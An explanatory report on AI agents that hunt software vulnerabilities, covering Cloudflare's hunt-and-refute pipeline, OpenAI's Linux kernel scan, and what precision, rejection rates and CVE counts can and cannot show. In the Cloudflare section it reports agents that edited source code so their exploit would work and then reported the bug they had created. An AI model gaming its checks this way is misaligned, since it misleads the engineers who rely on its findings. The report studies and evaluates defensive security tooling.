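# AI red-teaming agents in software security: how they work, what their makers report, and what those reports can support

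## What red-teaming agents do and how a reported flaw gets checked

A red-teaming agent is an AI program that attacks a computer system, with the owner's permission or in the owner's interest, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. "Agent" here means a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that plans and acts on its own. It reads source code, runs programs, sends requests to a website and uses the results to choose its next step. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it the tools to do this, splits the work into tasks and passes results between agents. In 2026 AI labs, security firms and cloud companies all offer such agents, and several publish large counts of the flaws their agents have found. These counts mean different things depending on who checked the flaws and how far each one got toward a fix.

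### Vulnerabilities, penetration tests and red teams

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. For example, if a web shop pastes whatever a visitor types in the search box straight into a database command, a visitor who types a fragment of database code may get back other customers' orders. Definitions vary in scope. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards institute, lists 18, and some cover office procedures and physical controls as well as software. The definition that matters most for counting is in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public list of disclosed vulnerabilities. It requires a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, so a bug with no effect on security should not count.

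In a penetration test, skilled testers attack a system for its owner and report how they got in. US federal guidance in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* distinguishes this from automated scanning because the testers try to duplicate an adversary's actions, within limits of time, resources and skill. A red team imitates an adversary more fully, often to test whether the defenders notice and respond. WTOP (2026), citing the World Economic Forum, traces the practice to the Cold War, when the US military used "enemy" teams to challenge its own strategies. NIST's glossary entry *red team* still defines one as a group of people.

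An agent can now do much of what those people do. According to Amazon Web Services (AWS), quoted in SecurityWeek, its penetration-testing agent draws up an attack plan from the customer's security requirements, design documents and source code, then changes the plan as it finds new addresses, error codes and credentials. A conventional scanner, by contrast, runs a fixed set of checks. A human tester can adapt as the agent does, but cannot work around the clock or on dozens of targets at once.

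That speed makes agents harder to control, and an agent improvising against a live system can break it or enter one that belongs to someone else. Picus Security therefore lets customers set the scope of a test, restrict destructive actions and stop everything with a kill switch, according to Lagonsin's *Picus launches autonomous penetration testing with controls* (2026). Cobalt has experienced testers review the agent's plans and enforce its scope in every engagement, according to Lagonsin's *Cobalt launches autonomous pentest for continuous testing* (2026).

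Red-teaming agents also produce a large number of claims that need checking. A language model can write a fluent, confident vulnerability report whether or not there is a vulnerability, and giving it tools does not prevent this. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, presented at the Black Hat conference in 2025, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at the security company XBOW, described an agent that seemed to have confirmed a break-in by reading a password file. Because of a quoting mistake in its command, the agent had read the password file on its own machine.

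### How the agents reached the market

Automated attacks on software predate language models. In 2016 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which machines competed without human control to find, exploit and patch flaws in programs written for the contest. They used techniques such as fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. By 2024 Google's Big Sleep agent, built on a language model, was reporting previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software, according to *SoK*, a survey of language models in vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026). *SoK* also finds that in early 2024 most models still carried out single steps in procedures that people had designed. By October 2025 agents had found, proved and patched flaws in real software without human intervention.

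The AI labs' main products here are code scanners, which read a company's source code and propose repairs. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Claude Security this way. OpenAI introduced its counterpart, Codex Security, as a research preview on March 6, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases AI Agent Security Tool for Research Preview* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak uses Codex Security to identify risky attack paths* reports that OpenAI also uses it in Daybreak, which tests likely flaws in isolated environments and is available to organizations on request. Security firms sell autonomous penetration tests, which attack the running application. Invicti (2026) announced one on July 30, and anyone can sign up for Aikido Attack. Cobalt launched its test in July and Picus in November, though Picus was still offering its fully agentic mode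 only in early access. Among the cloud companies, AWS (2026) made its agent generally available on March 31, and the agent can test systems hosted on AWS or with its competitors. Customers pay by the task hour. AWS (2026) says that since August they have been able to cap the hours, for instance at 20 or 30, after which the test stops and keeps whatever it has found. A short list of findings may therefore result from a low cap as well as from a secure application.

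### The route of a finding

A finding is one reported vulnerability, real or not. People in the field use "adversarial reviewer" for both red-teaming agents, which attack software and produce findings, and refuting agents, which try to disprove a finding before a person spends time on it. In Cloudflare's pipeline, for example, one agent hunts for flaws and another argues against what the first one reports. A poor red-teaming agent misses flaws or reports ones that don't exist, and a poor refuting agent fails to catch those false findings or discards real ones before anyone sees them.

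*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a long-established coordinator of vulnerability reports, lists the usual phases as discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The software's vendor or a coordinator validates the report after it arrives. Agent makers now do part of this validation before reporting a flaw, so the maker and the software's owner often each check the finding.

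A reported flaw begins as a candidate, a location that a model has flagged in the code or on a site, together with an account of what goes wrong there. The account may be wrong about what the code does, or it may describe the code correctly but be wrong about whether an attacker could reach it.

The next step is a proof of vulnerability, an input or procedure that demonstrates the flaw when someone runs it. For the web shop, this would be the exact text to type and the stranger's order that comes back. It matters who runs the proof. XBOW uses code with no AI in it to check its agents' evidence. Since May, AWS (2026) has supplied a script with each confirmed finding so that customers can repeat the attack.

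Proving that a program behaves in a certain way does not prove that the behavior is a flaw. Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of the web application on a home storage device, which often lets its user read any file on the device by design. An agent that proves it can read those files has not found a flaw. Other flaws are real but inherently hard to prove automatically. These include violations of business rules, such as one customer seeing another's invoice, because detecting them requires information about who is allowed to see what. A suspected flaw of this kind may be real even if the agent cannot prove it.

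Triage means deciding whether a finding is real, new and serious. Whether it is new depends partly on how flaws are counted. Two findings are duplicates if they describe the same underlying flaw, and under the CVE Program's rules the main test is whether a programmer could fix one without fixing the other. If one error can only occur after another, they count as a single vulnerability. Ten products that contain the same faulty library share one CVE number, but if each product's programmers made the mistake separately, each product gets its own. An agent that files a report for every page where the web shop's search box appears could produce twenty findings from one bad line of code.

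Severity is a rating of how much damage a flaw could do. Most public ratings use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores flaws from 0 to 10 and groups the scores as low, medium, high or critical. The score depends on assumptions about how hard the attack is and what the attacker would gain, and the flaw's finder and the software's owner may well assume different things. A rating of "high or critical" in a maker's announcement is therefore a judgment, and it is easier to interpret if readers know who made it.

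The finder then reports the flaw to the software's owner and, under coordinated disclosure, waits a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before publishing the details. An owner's confirmation is good evidence that the flaw is real, because the owner knows what the software is for and will have to do the repair. Silence is harder to interpret. For example, Dolan-Gavitt reported that a flaw in MapProxy, a program for serving maps, allowed outsiders to read files from the server, and its maintainers had not replied after 90 days.

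The waiting period also depends on nobody else finding the same flaw in the meantime. That used to be a reasonable assumption. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held, undisclosed vulnerabilities each year. In October 2026, however, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks, and people began trying to exploit it before the agreed waiting period had ended. As more people run similar agents on the same code, more of their findings will be real flaws that someone else has already found.

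A CVE record is a public entry, with a unique number, for one disclosed vulnerability. These records are weaker evidence than they appear, though outsiders like to count them because anyone can look them up. The organizations that assign the numbers include software makers, bug-bounty companies and vulnerability researchers. They need "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists, but they need not wait for a fix, and under the rules, they should lean toward assigning a number when they cannot reach a clear decision. According to the Linux kernel documentation, kernel developers identify changes that are potentially security issues, and those changes receive numbers automatically, so a kernel record need not mean that anyone has shown an attack.

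The CVE Program rejects few records after publishing them. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a member of the program's board, counted 40,480 records labelled 2025. The program had rejected 85 of them after publication, and 120 were disputed. These counts don't establish how many records are wrong. Beardsley suggests that most records may be basically sound, but also that the dispute process may be so laborious that only very annoyed people use it. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) also leaves some records unscheduled for further analysis because they fall outside its scope or it lacks the resources.

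A missing record proves equally little about whether a flaw is real. The rules advise against numbering flaws in products that were never publicly available, so a penetration test of a bank's internal system will normally add nothing to the public list, even if its findings are real.

The last step is the fix. A fix shows that the owner thought the problem was worth a change, but not that the problem is gone. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the vulnerability completely. AWS's agent can rerun a finding after a repair and mark it as resolved or still active. This shows the customer whether the original attack still works, but a different attack on the same cause might succeed. Users also have to install the fix, and in large companies a patch for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. By June 2026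 Anthropic was describing verification, disclosure and patching, rather than discovery, as the bottleneck in security, so a finding may be unfixed only because nobody has got to it yet.

### Precision, recall and rare flaws

Precision is the share of an agent's reported findings that are real, and recall is the share of the vulnerabilities present that it reports. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other. When flaws are rare, even a fairly accurate agent will have poor precision.

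In a hypothetical program, a certain flaw could occur in 1,000 places and does occur in 10 of them. An agent examines every place, detects 90% of the flawed ones, and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones.

| | Flawed places | Sound places | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports a flaw | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| Agent reports nothing | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

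Recall is 90%, but precision is 9 out of roughly 59, or about 15%, so whoever reads the reports will throw out about five of every six. If *b* is the share of places with the flaw, *r* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, precision equals *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*). With *b* at one in a hundred, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first.

Dolan-Gavitt made this argument in a Black Hat talk, using a medical test as an example. The test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

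By the same formula, to reach the precision above 90% that some makers report, the agent in the example could raise only one false alarm among its 990 sound places at the same detection rate. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. If the 59 findings go through a second test with the same error rates, about 8 true ones and 2 or 3 false ones survive. Precision rises to about 77%, but roughly one more real flaw is lost. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two copies of one model may well misread the same line in the same way, and then the second check removes far fewer false findings.

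A precision figure for one codebase does not apply to another, either. If experts have reviewed the code for years and only 1 place in 1,000 still has the flaw, the same agent with the same error rates has a precision below 2%. This is a good reason to keep a separate category for results on heavily audited code, as Lbath and colleagues do.

An easier way to achieve high precision is to report less. An agent that reports only its most certain finding may score 100% while missing nine flaws in ten. Recall would reveal the missed flaws, but nobody can calculate it for ordinary software because nobody knows how many flaws the software contains. Lbath and colleagues rate systems by precision for that reason. Measuring recall requires a target whose flaws are already known, usually because someone planted them.

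### Who did the checking

The same precision figure can come from a company's own staff, the owners of the software or a hired outside firm. Lbath and colleagues grade evidence accordingly. E1 is a result reported by the organization that built the system. E2 is a result reported with details others can check, such as named targets, published advisories or logs. E3 is a result that an independent party has confirmed. They treat benchmarks and contests separately, as complementary evidence, because the targets in them were built or prepared for the purpose.

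The grades describe where a result comes from. An E1 claim can be true, and an E3 confirmation covers only the findings that outsiders examined, which may be a small sample or one the maker chose. The grade can still affect a conclusion. Based on all the evidence, agents were finding and proving real flaws without human intervention by June 2025, but excluding the E1 results moves that date to August.

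The survey's grades deserve some caution because agents running on Anthropic's Claude models did most of the close reading and scoring, and Anthropic's systems are among those rated. Two of the human authors reviewed every step. In a first trial, they agreed with the software about how autonomous a system was in only 10 of 16 cases. After they spelled out their rules and the software rescored everything, they agreed on 107 of the 119 steps they kept.

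## Cloudflare's pipeline: one agent hunts, another tries to refute it

Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of websites and applications, has spent much of 2026 using AI models to look for vulnerabilities in its own software. One of them was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic let it use by invitation. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a post from May, describes the harness the company built to run such models over its code. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), published in June, presents a revised design and more numbers. Both versions include an agent that tries to refute another agent's findings. Other companies use the same idea. Mandiant's harness, for example, tries to disprove its own hypotheses before a person reproduces the exploit, according to PentesterLab (2026).

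Cloudflare first asked an ordinary coding agent to find vulnerabilities in a repository, the store of a program's source code. The agent produced findings, but the company estimates that one session could usefully cover only about a tenth of a percent of a 100,000-line repository before filling the context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. When the window is full, the software compresses the earlier text, and findings may be lost. The harness avoids this by splitting the search into many small jobs for separate agents.

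### The eight stages

In the first stage, recon, an agent reads a whole repository from the top down and assigns each subsystem to a subagent. It then produces an architecture document that explains how to build the program, where outside input enters, and where trusted parts meet untrusted ones. This stage also produces the first queue of hunting tasks.

In the hunt stage, each task combines one type of attack with a hint about where to look. For example, an agent might check one function for command injection, which lets an attacker's input run as a system command. About fifty agents hunt at a time, and they can compile and run attack code in a scratch directory. In the validate stage, another agent rereads the code and tries to disprove each finding.

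Hunters also flag areas they touched but did not cover thoroughly. The gapfill stage puts these back in the queue, because the model tends to drift toward types of attack that have already worked. The dedupe stage merges findings with the same root cause into one record.

Cloudflare considers the next stage, trace, the most important. It starts from a confirmed flaw in a shared library, meaning code that several programs use. For each of those programs, a tracing agent checks whether an attacker's input can reach the flaw from outside the system. The feedback stage turns each reachable flaw into new hunting tasks for the program that exposes it. In the report stage, an agent writes up the results in a fixed format and submits them to a searchable system.

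By June Cloudflare had changed several of these stages. Ordinary code now checks each finding before it goes to the refuting agent, for example by confirming that the cited files exist. The trace stage now creates the new hunting tasks itself. The feedback stage uses failed validations and shallow runs to improve the prompts of tasks still in the queue. A script has replaced the reporting agent. The stages from gapfill onward run during the hunt, so flaws found late go through the same checks as the others.

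Before filing a finding, hunters must also state who the attacker is and what boundary the attack crosses. Every confirmed finding needs a proposed patch and a test that demonstrates the flaw on the original code. These rules respond to earlier failures. Some agents had edited the source code to make their exploit work, then reported the bug they had created. Others had reported it as a flaw that a function designed to run commands could run commands.

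Findings that survive go into a second system, which runs on a different model. This system merges duplicates across runs and judges whether an attacker could exploit each flaw in practice, given how Cloudflare has deployed the software. It also drafts a fix, which a person must review before it is applied.

### Why the refuting agent works separately

Cloudflare tunes its hunting agents to over-report, because a minor flaw may become serious when combined with others. It also found that a model asked to find bugs will report bugs whether or not the code contains any. An agent with those instructions is a poor judge of its own findings, and in Cloudflare's experience it approves them. Cloudflare instructs a second agent to refute the findings by looking for an input check that stops the attack or an assumption that doesn't hold.

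Using a different model is meant to catch mistakes that a new prompt alone would not. Agents built on one model often behave alike in the same situation. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents building a game independently chose the same name for their code branch. A second model only partly solves this problem. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which language models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

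Cloudflare's two posts place the second model at different stages. The May post describes a refuting agent that runs on a different model from the hunting agent. The June post describes one model for the whole discovery harness and another for the system that judges the remaining findings. Under the June arrangement, the refuting agent may well miss the same errors as the hunting agent, leaving the second model to catch them later.

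The refuting agent also cannot file findings of its own. One reason for such a rule is that those findings would need a refuting agent too. Another is that an agent looking for new problems can lose track of the claim it was asked to check. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested how well agents sort the alerts of conventional code scanners into real flaws and false alarms. One model, DeepSeek Chat, did worse as an agent that could explore the code than when it answered a single prompt. In 145 of 1,303 paired runs, the model correctly dismissed the alert when answering a single prompt but wrongly upheld it as an agent. The agent had drifted from checking the alert to hunting for other problems, such as error messages that reveal information or missing cookie settings. A ban on new findings does not stop this drift, so the agent's verdict also has to be limited to the original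 claim.

Cloudflare asks "Is this code buggy?" and "Can an attacker reach the bug?" separately because the model answers narrower questions better. An agent may be able to answer the first by reading one function, but answering the second can require following calls through several repositories. The second question can also have different answers for the same bug, since a flaw in a shared library may be reachable in one program but not in another. Asking the questions separately also keeps a real flaw on record when nobody can currently reach it, in case a later change exposes it.

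### What a second agent does to precision and recall

In the earlier example of 1,000 places with 10 flaws, the hunting agent produced 9 true findings and about 50 false ones. If a refuting agent rejects 80% of the false findings and 10% of the true ones, about 8 true and 10 false findings remain. Precision rises from about 15% to 45%, and recall falls from 90% to 81%.

More generally, if the refuting agent rejects a share *s* of the false findings and a share *t* of the true ones, it multiplies the ratio of true to false findings by (1 − *t*) / (1 − *s*). Here that is 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. Precision improves only if *s* is greater than *t*, and recall cannot improve.

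The calculation changes if the two agents misread the same code in the same way. Suppose the refuting agent accepts every false finding that rests on a shared misreading, but still rejects 80% of the other false findings and 10% of the true ones.

| False findings that rest on a shared misreading | False findings left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 10 | 45% |
| A quarter | about 20 | 29% |
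| Half | about 30 | 21% |
| All | about 50 | 14% |

If the agents share half their mistakes, most of the gain in precision disappears. If they share all of them, precision is slightly lower than without the refuting agent, because that agent removes some true findings and no false ones. Recall is 81% in every row.

### Why a high rejection rate proves little

Many makers report how many candidates their refuting agents reject, because that is easy to count. Agarwal spent 31 days looking for defects in seven targets, including security libraries and compilers. In the first round, one agent argued that a candidate was a real flaw and two argued that it was not. These two saw only the claim, so the first agent's reasoning would not sway them. Later rounds added more reviewers, a practical test and a critic from a different family of models. The process rejected about 135 of roughly 171 security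 candidates, or 79%. The critic from the other family rejected only about five, but those had passed every earlier check.

Some of the rejected candidates may have been real, so a rejection rate of 79% is not the hunters' error rate. It doesn't measure the reviewers' skill either. In the worked example, the refuting agent rejects about 69% of the findings. An agent that rejected 69% of them at random would have the same rejection rate, but precision would stay at 15% and recall would drop to 28%. Telling the two agents apart requires checking which rejected findings were real, but Agarwal did not measure recall.

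Two of Agarwal's cases show that reviewers can endorse false findings and reject real ones. In the first, ten reviewers unanimously endorsed a supposed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that would have let an attacker learn about encrypted data from the program's responses. Another agent then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases, and the responses, which would have differed if the flaw were real, were identical. In the second, reviewers unanimously rejected an arithmetic overflow in lcms2, a color-management library, because they thought triggering it took a 174-megabyte file. They were wrong about whether an attacker could reach the bug. An agent with a different assignment found that 4.8 kilobytes was enough, and the flaw now has a CVE record.

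The reviewers also lowered the severity score in eight of the nine cases that Agarwal measured. Nine cases is a small sample, and agents told to attack a claim will tend to lower its score whether or not it was too high. However, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) offers some outside support for lowering the scores. It reports that the severities its models assigned were typically too high, judging by feedback from the software's maintainers.

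OpenAnt, an open-source system, rejected about half of the potential vulnerabilities it first flagged. Korda and Evron (2026, *OpenAnt*) ran it on eight projects with 64,132 functions in total. The system first discarded code that outside input cannot reach, then used a model to pick out the functions exposed to attack, which left 586. Claude Opus 4 flagged 376 of these as potentially vulnerable. The same model then played a remote attacker with a web browser but no administrator password or server access. It had to try several lines of attack, and an attack counted only if it harmed someone other than the attacker. After this step, 190 findings remained.

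OpenAnt then wrote and ran a test for each of the 190 findings, and 144 succeeded. Korda and Evron call this independent validation of the refuting step. The tests are better evidence than another model's opinion because they ran actual code. But a model in the same system wrote both the tests and the environment they ran in, and a test can succeed for the wrong reason. For example, one of Agarwal's proofs detected its own calculation instead of a leak in the software it was supposed to test. OpenAnt also didn't test the findings it had rejected, so the results don't show how many of those were real flaws.

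### How many real flaws get thrown out

Xiong and Zhang could count how many real flaws were wrongly dismissed because their main test set, the OWASP Benchmark, consists of small Java programs already known to be flawed or sound. At least one conventional scanner had raised a false alarm on 98.3% of the sound programs. The best combination they tried, Claude Sonnet 4 running in the SWE-agent framework, cut that to 6.3%. It also dismissed 314 of the 1,411 programs with real flaws, or about 22%. With those two rates, the refuting agent in the worked example would bring precision to about 69% and recall to 70%.

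The results behind these averages vary widely by type of flaw. The agent wrongly dismissed about 1% of the database-injection flaws and 0.4% of the cross-site scripting flaws, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in someone else's browser. It dismissed 77% of the weak-encryption flaws and 85% of the weak-hashing flaws. An agent can trace an injection flaw from the input to the dangerous command. To recognize weak encryption, it has to know which methods are still safe, and this agent sometimes treated these flaws as mere lapses in good practice. A company that relied on it could get a clean report despite having a lot of weak encryption.

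Precision can also be a poor guide to which refuting agent is better. Xiong and Zhang tested several combinations of agent framework and model on 50 scanner alerts from real Java projects. With GPT-5, one framework removed 28 of 30 false alarms but also 12 of 18 real flaws (two runs did not finish). That left six real flaws in a list of eight, a precision of 75%. With DeepSeek Chat, the same framework kept all 19 real flaws along with 19 false alarms, so its precision was only 50% even though its list contained more than three times as many real flaws.

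The best combination did much better on C and C++ code written after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended. It recognized 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed only one of 28 real flaws. Given a single prompt, the same model recognized only 8 of the false alarms, even when the prompt included every file the agent had opened. Much of the benefit therefore came from letting the agent look things up step by step. The sample is small, and all the alerts came from conventional scanners. Scanners and language models tend to make different mistakes, so these results may overstate how well the method would work in a pipeline like Cloudflare's, where a model also looks for the flaws.

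Galea Curmi and Wilde studied that case. They ran 24 combinations of model and agent software on a program in commercial use and had each model review its own findings in a fresh session. They then rechecked 1,232 reports that a model had explicitly rejected and found that 680 were real, 541 were false and 11 remained uncertain. More than half the rejections were wrong, but in many cases the model had kept another report of the same defect. After merging duplicates, they counted 455 real defects lost and 3,979 kept, summed over all 24 combinations. That is a loss of about 10%, the same as in the worked example.

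Their results also support using several models for the hunt. The combinations together found 265 distinct security flaws, while the most successful one found 160 over two runs, and 38 flaws were each found by only one model. Cloudflare likewise says that different models find different shares of the bugs, and argues that the harness matters more than the model. That seems truer of weaker models. When Galea Curmi and Wilde replaced a minimal prompt with a detailed one, GLM-5.1 rose from about 31 confirmed security flaws per run to 72, while the stronger GPT-5.5 rose only from 80 to 87.

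A refuting agent also cannot recover a flaw that never reaches it. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) shows one file that six harnesses dropped before it reached their model, five of them without notice.

### A refuting agent on live websites

Results outside the laboratory can look less impressive. *we built a hackbot* (Thacker and JD, 2026) describes an agent that two bug hunters built to search companies' websites for flaws that earn a reward. At first, about 80% of its findings were false. After they added a second agent solely to disprove findings, that share fell to about 60%.

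Of every 100 original findings, 20 were real. For those 20 to make up 40% of the list, the refuting agent must have removed at least 50 of the 80 false ones, and more if it also removed real ones. Whoever read the list still had to throw out three findings in every five. In the formula, the agent multiplied the ratio of true to false findings by about 2.7, compared with 4.5 in the worked example.

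Thacker and JD also report that 89% of their 126 findings were real. Companies had accepted or were still reviewing 77 of them, 35 were duplicates of earlier reports, and 14 were dismissed. The 89% therefore includes some reports that no company had yet confirmed. It is also hard to reconcile with a list that is 60% false, unless the pair or later improvements to the agent removed many bad findings before filing. The 60% figure describes an earlier point in the process and doesn't include the companies' judgment.

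### What Cloudflare's own figures can support

By June, Cloudflare's discovery harness had produced 20,799 raw candidates, of which about 12,057 survived validation. The other 42% included duplicates, candidates that needed a person to reproduce them, and candidates sent to a different process, so not all of them were false. Findings from another harness brought the total to 13,841. The second system removed 5,442 of these as duplicates and set aside 1,154 as low-risk or filed against the wrong code, which left engineers with 7,245 findings to act on.

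Over time, the share of candidate findings that the refuting agent rejected fell from 40% to 11%. Cloudflare says this happened because the recon stage now gives the hunting agents better information. That is plausible, but the rate would also have fallen if the refuting agent had started accepting weaker findings. Cloudflare has not published a manual check of a random sample of accepted and rejected findings, which could show which explanation is right.

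Cloudflare makes no claim about recall, but it tracks whether repeated runs keep finding new bugs, and they do. With the simple set of instructions that preceded the harness, a single run found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together.

Cloudflare's best-known figures are 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, with what its own team considers fewer false positives than human testers produce. The 2,000 presumably covers an earlier period or a narrower set of findings than the 7,245. All these figures are E1 evidence, the builder's own report. They deserve some weight because Cloudflare also owns the software being tested, so its engineers have to deal with the harness's findings, and it had little reason to keep expanding a system that mostly wasted their time. The figures are good evidence that the pipeline finds many real bugs in a large and varied body of code.

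Cloudflare has not said how many of the findings its engineers confirmed, so its figures don't show what share were real. The count of 400 depends on Cloudflare's own severity ratings. The comparison with human testers is an impression, with no published error rate for either. To test it, Cloudflare would have to give people and agents the same code and have someone judge both sets of findings without knowing which came from whom. Outsiders cannot run this test because the code and the findings are private. In June Cloudflare published the instructions from which it developed the harness, and said it hoped to release the harness too. Other companies can try those instructions on their own software, but their results will not show how many of Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs were real.

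## OpenAI's Linux kernel scan and repair programmes: the developer as main witness

On November 4, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which could give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs most web servers and, in adapted form, Android phones. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost of the run at $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw. Unlike Cloudflare, which tested its own software, OpenAI tested software that other people maintain. Its agents also produced a working attack for each flaw they counted. These attacks are good evidence that the flaws are real, which Cloudflare's figures couldn't establish, but weaker evidence that there are 948 of them, that nobody knew about them before, or that they affect the computers people use.

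All 948 are "local privilege escalation" flaws, which let an attacker who already has limited access to a machine become root, the account with permission to do anything. They can make a small break-in much worse, but they don't let a stranger break into a server over the internet.

### From candidates to working attacks

*$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux* (Antipov, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown. In mid-October OpenAI ran its agents on current kernel code in an isolated environment. They first chose 5,034 areas to examine, covering 2.8 million lines, or about 7% of the project. They had flagged 2,308 candidates within 12 hours.

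Other agents wrote test programs and ran them in virtual machines (simulated computers) with tools that detect memory errors. In 30 hours they reproduced 1,724 of the candidates. Another group tried to turn these errors into attacks that worked despite the kernel's modern defenses. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) calls this group exploit agents.

| Stage | Count | What it shows |
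|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 2,308 | A model suspects a flaw |
| Reproduced | 1,724 | A test program triggers an error |
| Root exploits | 1,169 | An attack gains full control |
| Root exploits after removing duplicates | 948 | OpenAI counts these as separate flaws |
| Fixed in the main kernel code when the ten-day study ended | 61 | Maintainers have accepted a repair |

The agents also produced 291 attacks that leaked information without gaining control.

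OpenAI's agents reproduced 1,724 of the candidate errors, or about 75%. That share isn't their precision, because some of the other 584 may be real but the system lacked either the time or the right conditions to confirm them. The reproduced errors also probably include duplicates, though OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) treats them as 1,724 vulnerabilities. If duplicates are as common among them as among the root exploits, there are closer to 1,400 separate flaws.

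Multiplying 948 by 14 to estimate the total for the whole kernel would also be a mistake, because the agents picked the 7% that looked most promising, and the rest may well have fewer flaws per line. The run also provides no count of the flaws the agents missed in the code they read.

### Why working attacks don't settle the count

Running code can expose mistakes that reviewers miss, as it did in Agarwal's OpenSSL case. But an attack that gains root proves only that the machine had some exploitable flaw, which may not be the one the agent was supposed to test.

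Antipov reports that in one early run, 20 of 200 successful attacks gained root through a flaw other than the one assigned. Such an attack doesn't show that the assigned flaw is exploitable, so counting that flaw as exploitable would be a mistake. OpenAI then tightened its procedure. At the earlier rate, about 95 of the 948 results in the final set would rest on the wrong flaw. The true figure is presumably lower, but measuring it would require manually checking a random sample of that set.

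The count also depends on the rule for duplicates. Removing them cut the list by about 19%, from 1,169 to 948. Antipov gives both totals but doesn't say how OpenAI decided that two attacks exploited the same flaw. The CVE Program counts flaws mainly by how many separate fixes they need, and counting attacks instead can give a much higher number. If five parts of the kernel call one faulty function, agents might write five different attacks on it. A program that compares the attacks could count five flaws, even though repairing that one function would stop all five attacks.

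OpenAI can test this because its agents drafted patches for all 948 flaws. It could apply one patch at a time and rerun every attack. If a patch for one flaw also stopped the attack on another, the two might share a cause, and a person could check. A patch can also break an attack for unrelated reasons, but this test would still be closer to the CVE rule than comparing the attacks themselves.

### Whether the flaws are new and affect ordinary users

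OpenAI's agents examined current code, so they would not normally have counted flaws that developers had already fixed there. They could still have counted flaws that someone else had reported but developers had not yet fixed. To find out how many of the 948 were new, someone would have to compare the full list with public records and the maintainers' private reports.

Whether the flaws affect ordinary users depends on which parts of the kernel a machine uses and how it is set up. According to OpenNET, OpenAI tested the attacks on typical Linux distributions, the packaged versions people install, with several standard protections turned on, which makes the result more relevant than a test on a kernel with its protections removed.

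OpenAI also tried the attacks in the environment used for kernelCTF, a Google contest in which people try to break into a hardened system that exposes less of the kernel. Only 21 of the root exploits worked there, about 2% of the headline figure of 948. That is still impressive, because contestants had demonstrated only 26 such exploits in all of 2026. But the low success rate also means that a company with similarly locked-down servers faces much less risk from these attacks than the headline figure suggests.

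### What the $1,280 covers

The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits, the units in which OpenAI charges for use of its models. Divided by 948, that is just under $1,280 per flaw. This average is fair in one respect, because it includes money spent on candidates that led nowhere. The cost was about $526 per candidate or $704 per reproduced error, so the cost per flaw depends on the stage at which flaws are counted.

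The $1,280 figure doesn't cover all the work behind the result. OpenAI's staff built the system, and there was at least one earlier run. People also checked the causes, attacks and proposed patches before sending reports to the kernel's developers, who then had to do their own review. A repaired flaw therefore costs a defender more than $1,280, perhaps much more.

It is also unclear whether anyone else could get the same result for that price. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the model as unreleased, while OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber. If Kovacs is right, outsiders can't yet repeat the run with the same model.

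OpenAI compares its costs with past prizes at the hacking contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN, where a comparable exploit earned roughly $20,000 to $70,000. At those rates, 948 exploits would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. The comparison is useful for a single exploit but less so for the total, because contest organizers pay those prices for exploits that are rare and would be unlikely to pay the same for each of 948.

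### What the kernel's maintainers have confirmed

OpenAI says its system "validated and generated patches" for 948 flaws, which means that it wrote proposed repairs. The kernel's maintainers decide whether to use them. Some coverage gave the impression that the flaws were already gone. Leong writes that OpenAI "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 of them, and the headline of Fadilpašić (2026) is *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*.

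When the ten-day study ended, 61 of the flaws in the main kernel code, about 6%, had been fixed. Another 43 had patches ready, and 299 were under public discussion. By then, OpenAI had sent the maintainers hundreds of reports and patches, starting with the most serious problems.

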